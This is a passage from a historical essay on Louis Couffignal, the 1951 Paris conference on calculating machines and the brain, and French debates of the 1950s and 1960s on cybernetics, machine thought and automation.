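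F.-H. Raymond had a rival French design that could have made the comparison awkward, but Couffignal asked him to speak only about analogue machines. The programme lists Raymond as presenting an electronic analyser for differential equations, and Couffignal's own project was the only French digital machine on show. Carpenter learned of the request from the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn in a private message, so Couffignal's motive is uncertain.

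### Wiener and McCulloch on brains

In his talk, Wiener asked whether a machine can recognise a form, or *Gestalt*, the psychologists' word for a pattern that a person perceives as a whole. People can recognise the letter A in any size and a word in any voice. Wiener thought machines could do this too, and gave two examples. McCulloch had tried to build a device that would let blind people read by ear, and its layout turned out to resemble the visual cortex. Another device turned speech into vibrations at a deaf person's fingertips. It produced very similar patterns when different people spoke the same word, and different patterns when the same person spoke different words.

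Wiener then suggested that a machine might "perceive" shapes in a space of four or more dimensions, which human nerves cannot. The mathematician Stefan Bergman studied functions that need such a space to represent them. Wiener found this use of machines more interesting than arithmetic. Brock calls the talk remarkable, while Carpenter finds little substance in it. Carpenter is right about the last part of the talk, which was speculation, but the fingertip device was a real if modest result because it kept the word constant while the voice changed.

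McCulloch, a neurophysiologist from Illinois, began by objecting to the title of the conference, because he worried about seeing calculating machines and human thought side by side. He said that brains are calculating machines, but that the calculating machines people make "are not yet brains".

One reason he gave was that a brain has to keep an animal and its species alive in a changing world. It does this through many linked feedbacks that hold temperature, blood pressure and posture steady, which makes it more like the automatic control of a factory than like a calculator. He also argued that calculation began with people moving pebbles from one pot to another, and that the machines had taken over the work of the hand. Finally, the machines could not work out for themselves what a word like "and" or "or" means when it reaches them as one more string of digits, although every child soon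 learns this.

McCulloch thought that a machine able to do so would have to store its operations and numbers in the same form, and treat each item as an order or a number depending on earlier results. This description comes very close to that of a stored-program computer. He considered these abilities necessary but not sufficient for having "the idea of an idea".

### Lapicque against the homeostat

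Ashby, a psychiatrist from Gloucester, agreed that brains and calculators probably work on different principles. A calculator carries out whatever instructions people give it. He argued that, for a biologist, the brain is an organ of survival like any other, whose task is to keep vital quantities such as body temperature within safe limits. His homeostat, built from surplus bomb controllers, was meant to show how a brain might learn to do this without instructions.

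The device had four units, each with a needle, and every unit affected the others. Some units represented the brain and the rest its surroundings. Ordinary feedback pushed the needles toward the centre. If a needle went past its limit, a second feedback kept changing the settings of the first at random until the needles came back.

A simplified, invented version with one needle shows why this works. Suppose that at every step the surroundings multiply the needle's distance from the centre by 2, and the brain's setting multiplies it by 0.8. The distance then grows by a factor of 1.6 per step, from 1 to 10.5 in five steps. If the limit is 10, the device switches to another setting. With 0.9, the needle would move away even faster, so the device would switch again. With 0.3, the factor is 0.6, and the distance falls to 6.3, 3.8 and then 2.3. If the operator then changes the surroundings so that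 they multiply the distance by 5, the old setting fails (0.3 × 5 = 1.5) and the search starts again.

Lapicque, who was chairing, attacked Ashby's whole conception almost as soon as Ashby finished speaking, and said the homeostat represented the human brain very imperfectly. Others tried to calm the dispute. One participant called it a quarrel over words, another called it a misunderstanding about vocabulary, and a third defended Ashby by appealing to the philosopher Henri Bergson.

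The disagreement was probably about more than words. In his abstract, Paul Chauchard, Lapicque's pupil, reports Lapicque's view that self-regulating circuits can explain only the simplest reflexes. Lapicque thought anything more complex needed a central post that receives all the messages and prepares the whole nervous system for the next action, and Chauchard believed he had evidence of one at the base of the brain. Ashby's homeostat has no central post. Its parts act on one another until they reach a balance, so if Ashby was right about the brain, Lapicque's central post was unnecessary.

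### What counts as a machine

The mathematician André Lichnerowicz complained that nobody had defined the word "machine", and suggested that a machine is a model, in space and time, of a mathematical structure. Couffignal defined it less abstractly, as a set of material parts, "inanimate or even animate", whose purpose is to replace a person in an operation that people have defined in advance.

The definition suits his own calculator and, because it allows animate parts, would even cover the roomful of clerks on which he had modelled it. It also fits the chess player that Leonardo Torres Quevedo had built and his son Gonzalo demonstrated on the Friday. With a king and a rook, this machine could always checkmate a lone king. It announced check through a gramophone, lit a lamp when its opponent made an illegal move and stopped playing after the third. Gonzalo explained that the machine seemed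 to use judgement only because its builder had fixed in advance what it should do in every position.

It is harder to say whether the homeostat counts as a machine in Couffignal's sense, because Ashby had defined the result he wanted but the homeostat had to find the settings that would produce it. The answer depends on how much of an operation people must define.

The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Couffignal's closing paper. He had said that imagination is whatever is not defined beforehand. One member replied that, by that definition, machines sometimes have imagination, for example when they meet unforeseen conditions and do something nobody designed. Georges Boulanger, a professor at Mons in Belgium, interrupted to ask whether a broken-down engine shows imagination.

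Boulanger's joke defeats the member's argument, since behaviour can be unforeseen and still worthless, but it does not establish Couffignal's position. If machines by definition do only what people have defined, and imagination is by definition what nobody has defined, then machines cannot imagine. That conclusion follows from the definitions alone and would hold however cleverly a machine behaved.

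Boulanger had asked whether a machine could one day become conscious of itself and of the outside world. A participant named Salet answered that it is scientifically meaningless to say a machine has or lacks consciousness. He said a machine's intelligence only reflects its designer's, and that he would call machines intelligent once they could invent and build other machines. The engineer Jacques Pottier was more hopeful, and thought a machine could learn by trying out hypotheses, as the homeostat tries out settings, and remembering which had worked. He thought this ability, combined with Wiener's recognition of forms, might produce something like intuition.

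### Couffignal's closing paper

Couffignal gave the last paper, on "some new analogies" between the structures of calculating machines and those of the brain. He argued that calculating machines have both permanent and temporary memory and work by sending short pulses through complicated circuits. He thought that a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, was built like a transistor, the electronic switch invented a few years earlier. So he inferred that the brain's permanent memory might consist of synaptic "flip-flops", or two-state circuits, and its temporary memory of a passing electrical effect in the same tissue.

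He then placed the rules of logic in the wiring of the nerves and offered biological definitions of consciousness and the subconscious. He suggested that the sense of time might lie in whatever produces the alpha rhythm, a regular electrical wave in the brain.

The day before, McCulloch had given a reason to doubt the flip-flops. He estimated how much a person sees and remembers, and found far more items than the brain has nerve cells. He concluded that memories must be stored in something smaller than a cell, perhaps molecules, or in changes to the many connections between cells. Synapses could meet that requirement, but Couffignal included no such calculation in his abstract and based his flip-flops only on a structural similarity.

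In 1951, with Lapicque in the chair, Couffignal was still arguing from structure. This is odd, because in 1962 he dismissed the likeness the two had discussed during the war as merely structural. Either during the war he gave up only the comparison with the cerebellum, or his general doubts about such comparisons came later than his account suggests. Either possibility supports Brock's picture of a lasting belief in deep analogies.

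At the end, Couffignal proposed studying the brain indirectly by comparing the ideal logic that machines make possible with the logic people actually use. He cited work by a M. Belin-Milleron suggesting that everyone reasons from a few fixed ideas belonging to their civilisation. Couffignal expected the comparison to increase the "social reach" of each person's intelligence and the intellectual potential of humanity. Brock takes this to mean that people should learn to think like computers. That is a fair reading, because Couffignal measures human reasoning against the machine's ideal, but the abstract presents the improvement as a benefit of the research and gives no method for achieving it.

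Grey Walter closed the meeting with the words "Here ends the congress of the sorcerer's apprentices." He had shown his "artificial animals", small wheeled robots that steered towards a light and around obstacles.

### Was government discussed?

None of the conference's paper titles or French abstracts deals with the governing machine, or more generally with forecasting or directing a society. Wiener had answered Dubarle in print only the year before, but he talked about forms. The exchanges that Mouyssinat and Carpenter report from the proceedings are about brains, logic and the meaning of words.

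The state was present mainly as a customer and an employer, rather than as the shrewdest player Dubarle had described. E. W. Cannon of the US National Bureau of Standards described computers on order for the census, air force accounts and army maps. Couffignal had foreseen this kind of administrative calculation for his own machine. The French members included military engineers, many official statisticians and an engineer from the prime minister's office.

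### First conference on artificial intelligence, or a missed chance?

The historian of computing Herbert Bruderer argued in 2017 that the Paris meeting could be regarded as "the first major conference of artificial intelligence", a description usually given to the 1956 Dartmouth meeting in the United States. Mouyssinat agrees, pointing out that the Rockefeller Foundation helped fund both meetings. He also regards *Automata Studies*, an American collection of 1956, as leading to Dartmouth. It dealt with the same questions about brains and machines as the Paris meeting, and its contributors included Ashby and the British mathematician Albert Uttley, who had both spoken in Paris. Uttley had told the audience there that a machine could discover a property shared by every object in a group, a simple kind of inductive reasoning.

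Carpenter thinks the meeting fell short of its purpose. It brought together most of Europe's computer builders, the leading cyberneticists and some fifteen neurologists and doctors, but produced no synthesis. He blames confused aims, many speakers' difficulty with French, and above all a failure to see that stored-program computers would change everything. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, who had thought hardest about intelligent machinery, were absent. Only one speaker mentioned Turing, and nobody mentioned the article on machine intelligence he had published a few months earlier.

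Carpenter's main criticism is sound, but McCulloch deserves more credit than Carpenter gives him. McCulloch connected the storage of orders and numbers in a common form with the question of thought, which Carpenter says the others failed to do. Nobody seems to have pursued the connection.

Bruderer's claim depends on what "artificial intelligence" means. If it means any attempt to build devices that recognise, learn or reason, the third part of the conference qualifies. But the homeostat, the robots and the chess player were each built for one purpose, and no one presented a program that made a general computer reason. Brock suggests more modestly that the conference helped to form a community of people interested in minds and machines together. The proceedings came out in 1953, in French only, and Mouyssinat admits that few people ever cited them, so the meeting can hardly have started a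 field that developed mostly in English.

The conference had more definite effects in France. De Latil wrote a popular book on cybernetics after attending. Mounier-Kuhn believes that the conference helped establish numerical analysis (the study of methods for calculating by machine) in French universities and was the first gathering of what became the national computing community.

### Namur

Couffignal also kept a useful ally in Boulanger, who had been secretary of the second part of the conference. The two men worked together again in 1956. The first international congress of cybernetics took place in Namur, Belgium, from 26 to 29 June that year, and afterwards they founded the International Association for Cybernetics. A second congress met there in September 1958.

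## Couffignal's writings beside those of enthusiasts and critics

Couffignal was writing about machines that reason before cybernetics had a name. In 1942 the Comité national de l'organisation française, which promoted scientific management, marked the three hundredth anniversary of Blaise Pascal's calculating machine. Couffignal contributed a paper on mechanical calculation and accounting and titled its second part "From the calculating machine to the reasoning machine". Mouyssinat, who cites the paper, reports that when Couffignal presented his plan for such a machine, he claimed that "la logique toute entière est mécanisable" ("all of logic can be mechanized"). Couffignal relied on the work of Jacques Herbrand, a French logician who had died in 1931.

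### How much logic a machine can do

The claim is true of the simplest kind of logic, which deals with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "implies". An example is the inference "if p implies q, and p, then q", where p and q are any two statements. Each statement is either true or false, so there are four cases. Logicians count "p implies q" as false only when p is true and q is false.

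| p | q | p implies q | Are both premises true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | no |
| false | true | true | no |
| false | false | true | no |

Both premises are true only in the first row, where q is also true, so the inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A machine can check this without understanding p or q, because relays can store "true" and "false" as easily as 1 and 0. The method works for any number of statements, but each new one doubles the number of rows. At a thousand rows a second, a machine would need about 17 minutes for 20 statements and about 35 years for 40.

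Mathematics also needs "every" and "some", which belong to first-order logic. A statement about every number covers infinitely many cases, so no table can list them all. Herbrand made tables usable again by proving that if a conclusion follows from its premises, a finite number of particular cases is enough to show it. For example, suppose every machine wears out, and a certain calculator is a machine. The first premise has the particular case "if this calculator is a machine, it wears out", and the table above then shows that the calculator wears out. For harder problems, the machine adds one case after another until a table gives the answer.

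A machine using Herbrand's method may never stop when the conclusion does not follow. For example, "every number has a number after it" does not imply that some number comes before 0, as the series 0, 1, 2, 3, ... shows. But a machine asked whether it does would try the number after 0, then the number after that, without ever stopping.

A person sees the pattern at once, and an engineer could give the machine a rule for spotting it. In 1936, however, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no set of such rules can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is logically valid. Turing showed how to write, for any computing machine, a statement that is valid exactly when the machine will at some point print a certain symbol. A procedure that decided every statement could therefore predict whether any machine would print that symbol. But someone could then build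 a machine that uses the procedure to get the prediction about itself and does the opposite, so no such procedure can exist.

Couffignal's words could mean that a machine can in principle find any proof that exists, which is true, or that it can settle every question in logic, which is false. Mouyssinat says Couffignal did not know Turing's work, which is easy to believe of a Frenchman in 1942. That excuse is weaker after January 1951, when F. M. Colbrook of Britain's National Physical Laboratory cited Turing's 1936 paper by title at Couffignal's own conference. However, Colbrook called the paper very abstract and mentioned it only to explain how his laboratory's computer project had begun.

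Couffignal's own calculator could have filled in a truth table, but because it had no conditional branches, someone would have had to stop it when Herbrand's search succeeded.

The theorem of 1936 does not prove that people can outthink machines, since nobody has shown that people can decide every statement either. In *La tête au-delà des murs*, a chapter of a later French book on artificial intelligence, Braffort concluded that no theorem of mathematical logic prevented the field from developing further.

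### Whether machines think

Couffignal published *Les machines à penser* ("Thinking machines"), a 153-page book, in 1952. A German translation followed in 1955, with a foreword by the philosopher Max Bense. The title sounds bolder in English than in French, where such phrases name a machine's job without implying that it has a person's skill, as in *machine à coudre* (sewing machine). Historians quote very little from the book, so the best guide to Couffignal's view is the definition he had given the year before, that a machine replaces a person in an operation people have defined in advance. By that definition, a machine can do any mental work that someone has fully specified, and calling this "thinking" adds nothing to the description.

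Pierre de Latil reached a similar position in *La pensée artificielle* (1953), though with more enthusiasm. According to Johnson, who compares the early French introductions to cybernetics, de Latil called a machine a recorder of thought that takes over a piece of reasoning a person has already done. He thought it a mistake to credit machines with attention, memory, judgement or imagination. He would not even say that they make errors, and preferred the word *écart* (deviation).

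De Latil ranked machines by their degree of automatism, from the hand tool at zero, through machines with a rigid programme, to those that adapt to their surroundings. He put computers low on this scale because he thought their programmes were rigid. This was a fair description of Couffignal's calculator but not of the Manchester machine, whose next instruction could depend on a result. Yet de Latil admired Couffignal. He contrasted American "gigantisme" with the finesse of European science, and his example of finesse was the research at the Institut Blaise Pascal, although Couffignal's large calculator had no builder by the time the book came out.

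Albert Ducrocq, the showman of the group, built a family of robot animals. *The Ducrocq family of cybernetic animals were named "Miso"* identifies three of them as tortoises called Barbara, Cesare and Felapton, which are medieval names for valid forms of syllogism. His "Calliope" composed sentences by choosing words at random. Couffignal remarked in 1951 that imagination is whatever nobody has defined beforehand. Ducrocq had fixed Calliope's vocabulary and rules but not its sentences, so by that standard it had some imagination, much as Boulanger's broken-down engine did.

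In *La cybernétique* (1954), a 128-page introduction, Georges-Théodule Guilbaud complained that the public confused cybernetics with robots, "thinking" machines and anything electronic. He noted that *servo-mécanismes* had even become *cerveaux mécaniques* (mechanical brains) in some accounts. He gave more than half the book to the mathematics of codes and messages.

The philosopher Raymond Ruyer went further and argued that machines could not think even in principle. He first wrote on the "myths and realities" of cybernetics in *Les Temps modernes* in 1952, and published a book, *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information*, in 1954. According to Gagnon's *Ruyer and His Elements Towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination* (2024), the book's argument starts from a comparison with heat engines. Just as no engine can run forever on its own output, no chain of machines can keep supplying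 itself with information. The information must have come from outside the chain, and Ruyer held that only a consciousness could have supplied it.

He also separated two ways of responding to a signal. Petitpierre (2024) calls them thematic and automatic, and follows Ruyer in denying that the first can be reduced to the second. A fire alarm reacts to a set amount of smoke. A person who hears a shout, smells burning or reads a notice understands the same thing each time, and can leave by the door or the window. For Ruyer, someone acting consciously sees all the possible routes at once and chooses one for its value. Ashby's homeostat, by contrast, only changed its settings until it happened to reach a balance.

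Ruyer's first argument depends on what "information" means. In Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory, a source produces information whenever its output is uncertain. Eight tosses of a fair coin produce eight bits without any mind putting them there. Calliope produced information in this sense with every word it selected. Ruyer's comparison therefore fails for information as Shannon defined it and can hold only for information that means something to somebody. Gagnon likewise observes that the mathematical definition has little to do with form or purpose. But if Ruyer is talking about meaningful information, his argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, that meaning needs a consciousness.

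François Bonsack raised a different objection at a 1965 symposium at Royaumont, criticising the idea that information originates only with human beings. Gagnon partly agrees, because Ruyer's view seems to imply that the world could not keep any order without people to supply it. The contrast between alarm and person still holds despite both objections. Wiener's fingertip device kept a word constant across voices, which was at most a first step towards the thematic kind of response.

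### What the machines would replace

The popularisers were confident about automation. Ducrocq explained it in *Découverte de la cybernétique* (1955) with the example of a ship, where the captain chooses the port, the pilot works out the course and watches for drift, and the helmsman moves the rudder. With early tools, a person had to do all three jobs and supply the muscle power. Steam replaced the muscle power, but long chains of gears and rods worked loose, so factories still needed workers to watch the product and correct the machine. Ducrocq thought it degrading to use a person "comme simple maillon" (as a mere link) in a control loop. He wrote that electronics would end this, and that people who had ceased to serve as motors would also cease to serve as helmsmen.

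De Latil gave a chapter to the coming "factories without men". He dismissed the fear that machines would subjugate humanity, because at every stage people give the machines their programme and set its limits. He argued that each new instrument was an extra organ that let people take in and act on more of the world. Johnson finds little of Wiener's worry about automation and weapons in these books, apart from one passage where de Latil concedes that the most miraculous machines seem usable only "pour des œuvres de mort" (for works of death). Ducrocq remarked coolly that a candle flame, with a photoelectric cell and enough amplifiers, could set off a hydrogen bomb.

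Ruyer was as calm about this as de Latil, but for a different reason. *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla* (2023) quotes him calling such fears "entirely childish", because he believed that something transcendent in man will always frame his machines. Neither reply addresses the fear Wiener and Béguin had expressed about the people behind the machines, since workers can still be dismissed when a human being writes the programme.

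In the spring of 1953 the Communist critic André Lentin published "La cybernétique: problèmes réels et mystification" in *La Pensée*, a review close to the French Communist Party. He separated the real problems of cybernetics from the mystification around them. The same year, the Soviet journal *Voprosy filosofii* published "Whom does cybernetics serve?", signed "Materialist". Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*, an essay on the nature of cybernetics, calls the two articles analogous. Lentin's probably came first, since the Soviet one appeared in the journal's fifth issue of the year, so he is unlikely to have copied it. Soviet hostility to cybernetics was already well known, however.

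Historians describe the communist reaction differently. Johnson calls it extremely negative until Soviet policy changed in the mid-1950s. Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, finds that French Marxists developed little criticism of cybernetics, probably because they continued to see the machine as freeing the worker. Both can be right if the attacks were fierce but few. Moatti's explanation also suggests that the quarrel was over who would own the automated factory rather than over automation itself, since a communist could share Ducrocq's hope of releasing workers from the control loop.

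Couffignal does not appear in these accounts as a target or as someone who replied. He had no lasting difficulty with the communist world. He directed "Information et cybernétique", a series that the Paris firm Gauthier-Villars published jointly with a scientific publisher in Poland. The series included Prudhomme's *La construction des machines automatiques* (1962), a manual on building automatic machines.

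### A general theory of machines

Couffignal was most interested in a general science of machines, which he had wanted since his thesis. Le Roux's *L'impossible constitution d'une théorie générale des machines?* compares him with Lafitte and Riguet, who shared that ambition, but Wiener did not. Johnson quotes Le Roux's remark that *Cybernetics* does not present itself as a general theory of machines, and that the French drew it into that discussion.

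The steam engine's governor can illustrate how Lafitte, Couffignal and Riguet differed. Lafitte, who thought in terms of evolution, would have asked which earlier devices it descended from and classed it among his "reflex" machines, which adjust to outside conditions. Couffignal would have asked what job it does. Le Roux says that Couffignal's "mechanical analysis" foreshadowed functional analysis, in which engineers describe a device by the functions it must perform before deciding what to build it from. In this approach, spinning weights and an electronic circuit count as the same part if both hold the speed steady. Riguet would have looked for an algebra to represent the governor and every other machine in the same symbols.

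Guilbaud credited Lafitte in 1954 as a forerunner of cybernetics, but few others had heard of him. *The “mécanologie”* records that Gilbert Simondon, whose 1958 thesis on technical objects became a classic of French philosophy, learned of Lafitte only in 1968.

Because Couffignal's approach considers only the job a thing does, whatever its material, it allows a calculating office, a calculator and perhaps a brain to be studied together. It also explains his weakness for analogies, since two things can look alike and do different jobs, as he and Lapicque found with the cerebellum. He also applied the method beyond machines, in a 1952 text on how to organise research in the "comparative sciences", *L’organisation des recherches de sciences comparées*.

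### The art of effective action

Guilbaud's introduction had appeared in *Que sais-je?*, a series of short, cheap paperbacks. In 1963 the publisher replaced it with a new book by Couffignal under the same title, *La cybernétique*. Johnson suggests that Guilbaud's heavy emphasis on information theory had unbalanced his book, and calls Couffignal's "more workmanlike".

Couffignal defined cybernetics as the art of making action effective, without mentioning machines or feedback. McGill University's *Tool Module* translates this as "the art of assuring efficiency of action", but the French *efficacité* refers more to reaching a goal than to reaching it without waste. Unlike Wiener, who had named a science and defined it by what it studies, Couffignal called cybernetics an art and defined it by its purpose.

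Couffignal's definition changes what counts as cybernetics. A manager who redesigns a form so that clerks stop misreading it is practising cybernetics in Couffignal's sense, because the clerks' action becomes more effective, even though no device corrects itself. Ducrocq would not have called this cybernetics, because he reserved the word for control with a feedback loop. Conversely, the circuits that steady a sleeping animal's temperature are a standard case for Wiener, but they fit Couffignal's definition only if keeping warm is an action. The definition was a natural conclusion for a man who had compared a calculator to an assembly line. It also suited French usage in the 1960s and 1970s, when, as Moatti notes, "cybernetics" often meant a science of organisations.

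On this view, automation is one of several ways to get a result, and a factory should automate a task only where a machine would achieve the goal better than a reorganised team. But Couffignal's definition does not specify which goals are worth having, so an efficient census and an efficient deportation would both satisfy it. Wiener would have called it an art of know-how. On this evidence, it would be unfair to count Couffignal among Béguin's technocrats, because someone can teach the art of reaching goals without believing that nothing else matters.

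Guilbaud had expressed the same division of labour more carefully. He quoted the navigator Bougainville on the pilot of a ship, who makes sure the helmsmen keep to the captain's route but neither holds the tiller nor gives the orders. For Guilbaud, cybernetics was the pilot's job. Couffignal's 1951 definition of a machine also implies a captain, since people must define the operation first. Neither man said who should fill the captain's role in governing a country.

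In the passages that historians quote, Couffignal writes about accounts, postal cheques, logic, brains and the organisation of work, but never about the political government of a society by machine. These passages are a small selection from three decades of writing, and he may have taken up the question in unquoted parts of the 1952 or 1963 book. Le Roux's annex *Couffignal et la cybernétique* (2018) would be the natural place to look next. Unless a passage on the subject turns up, there is no basis for saying that Couffignal welcomed or feared Dubarle's governing machine.
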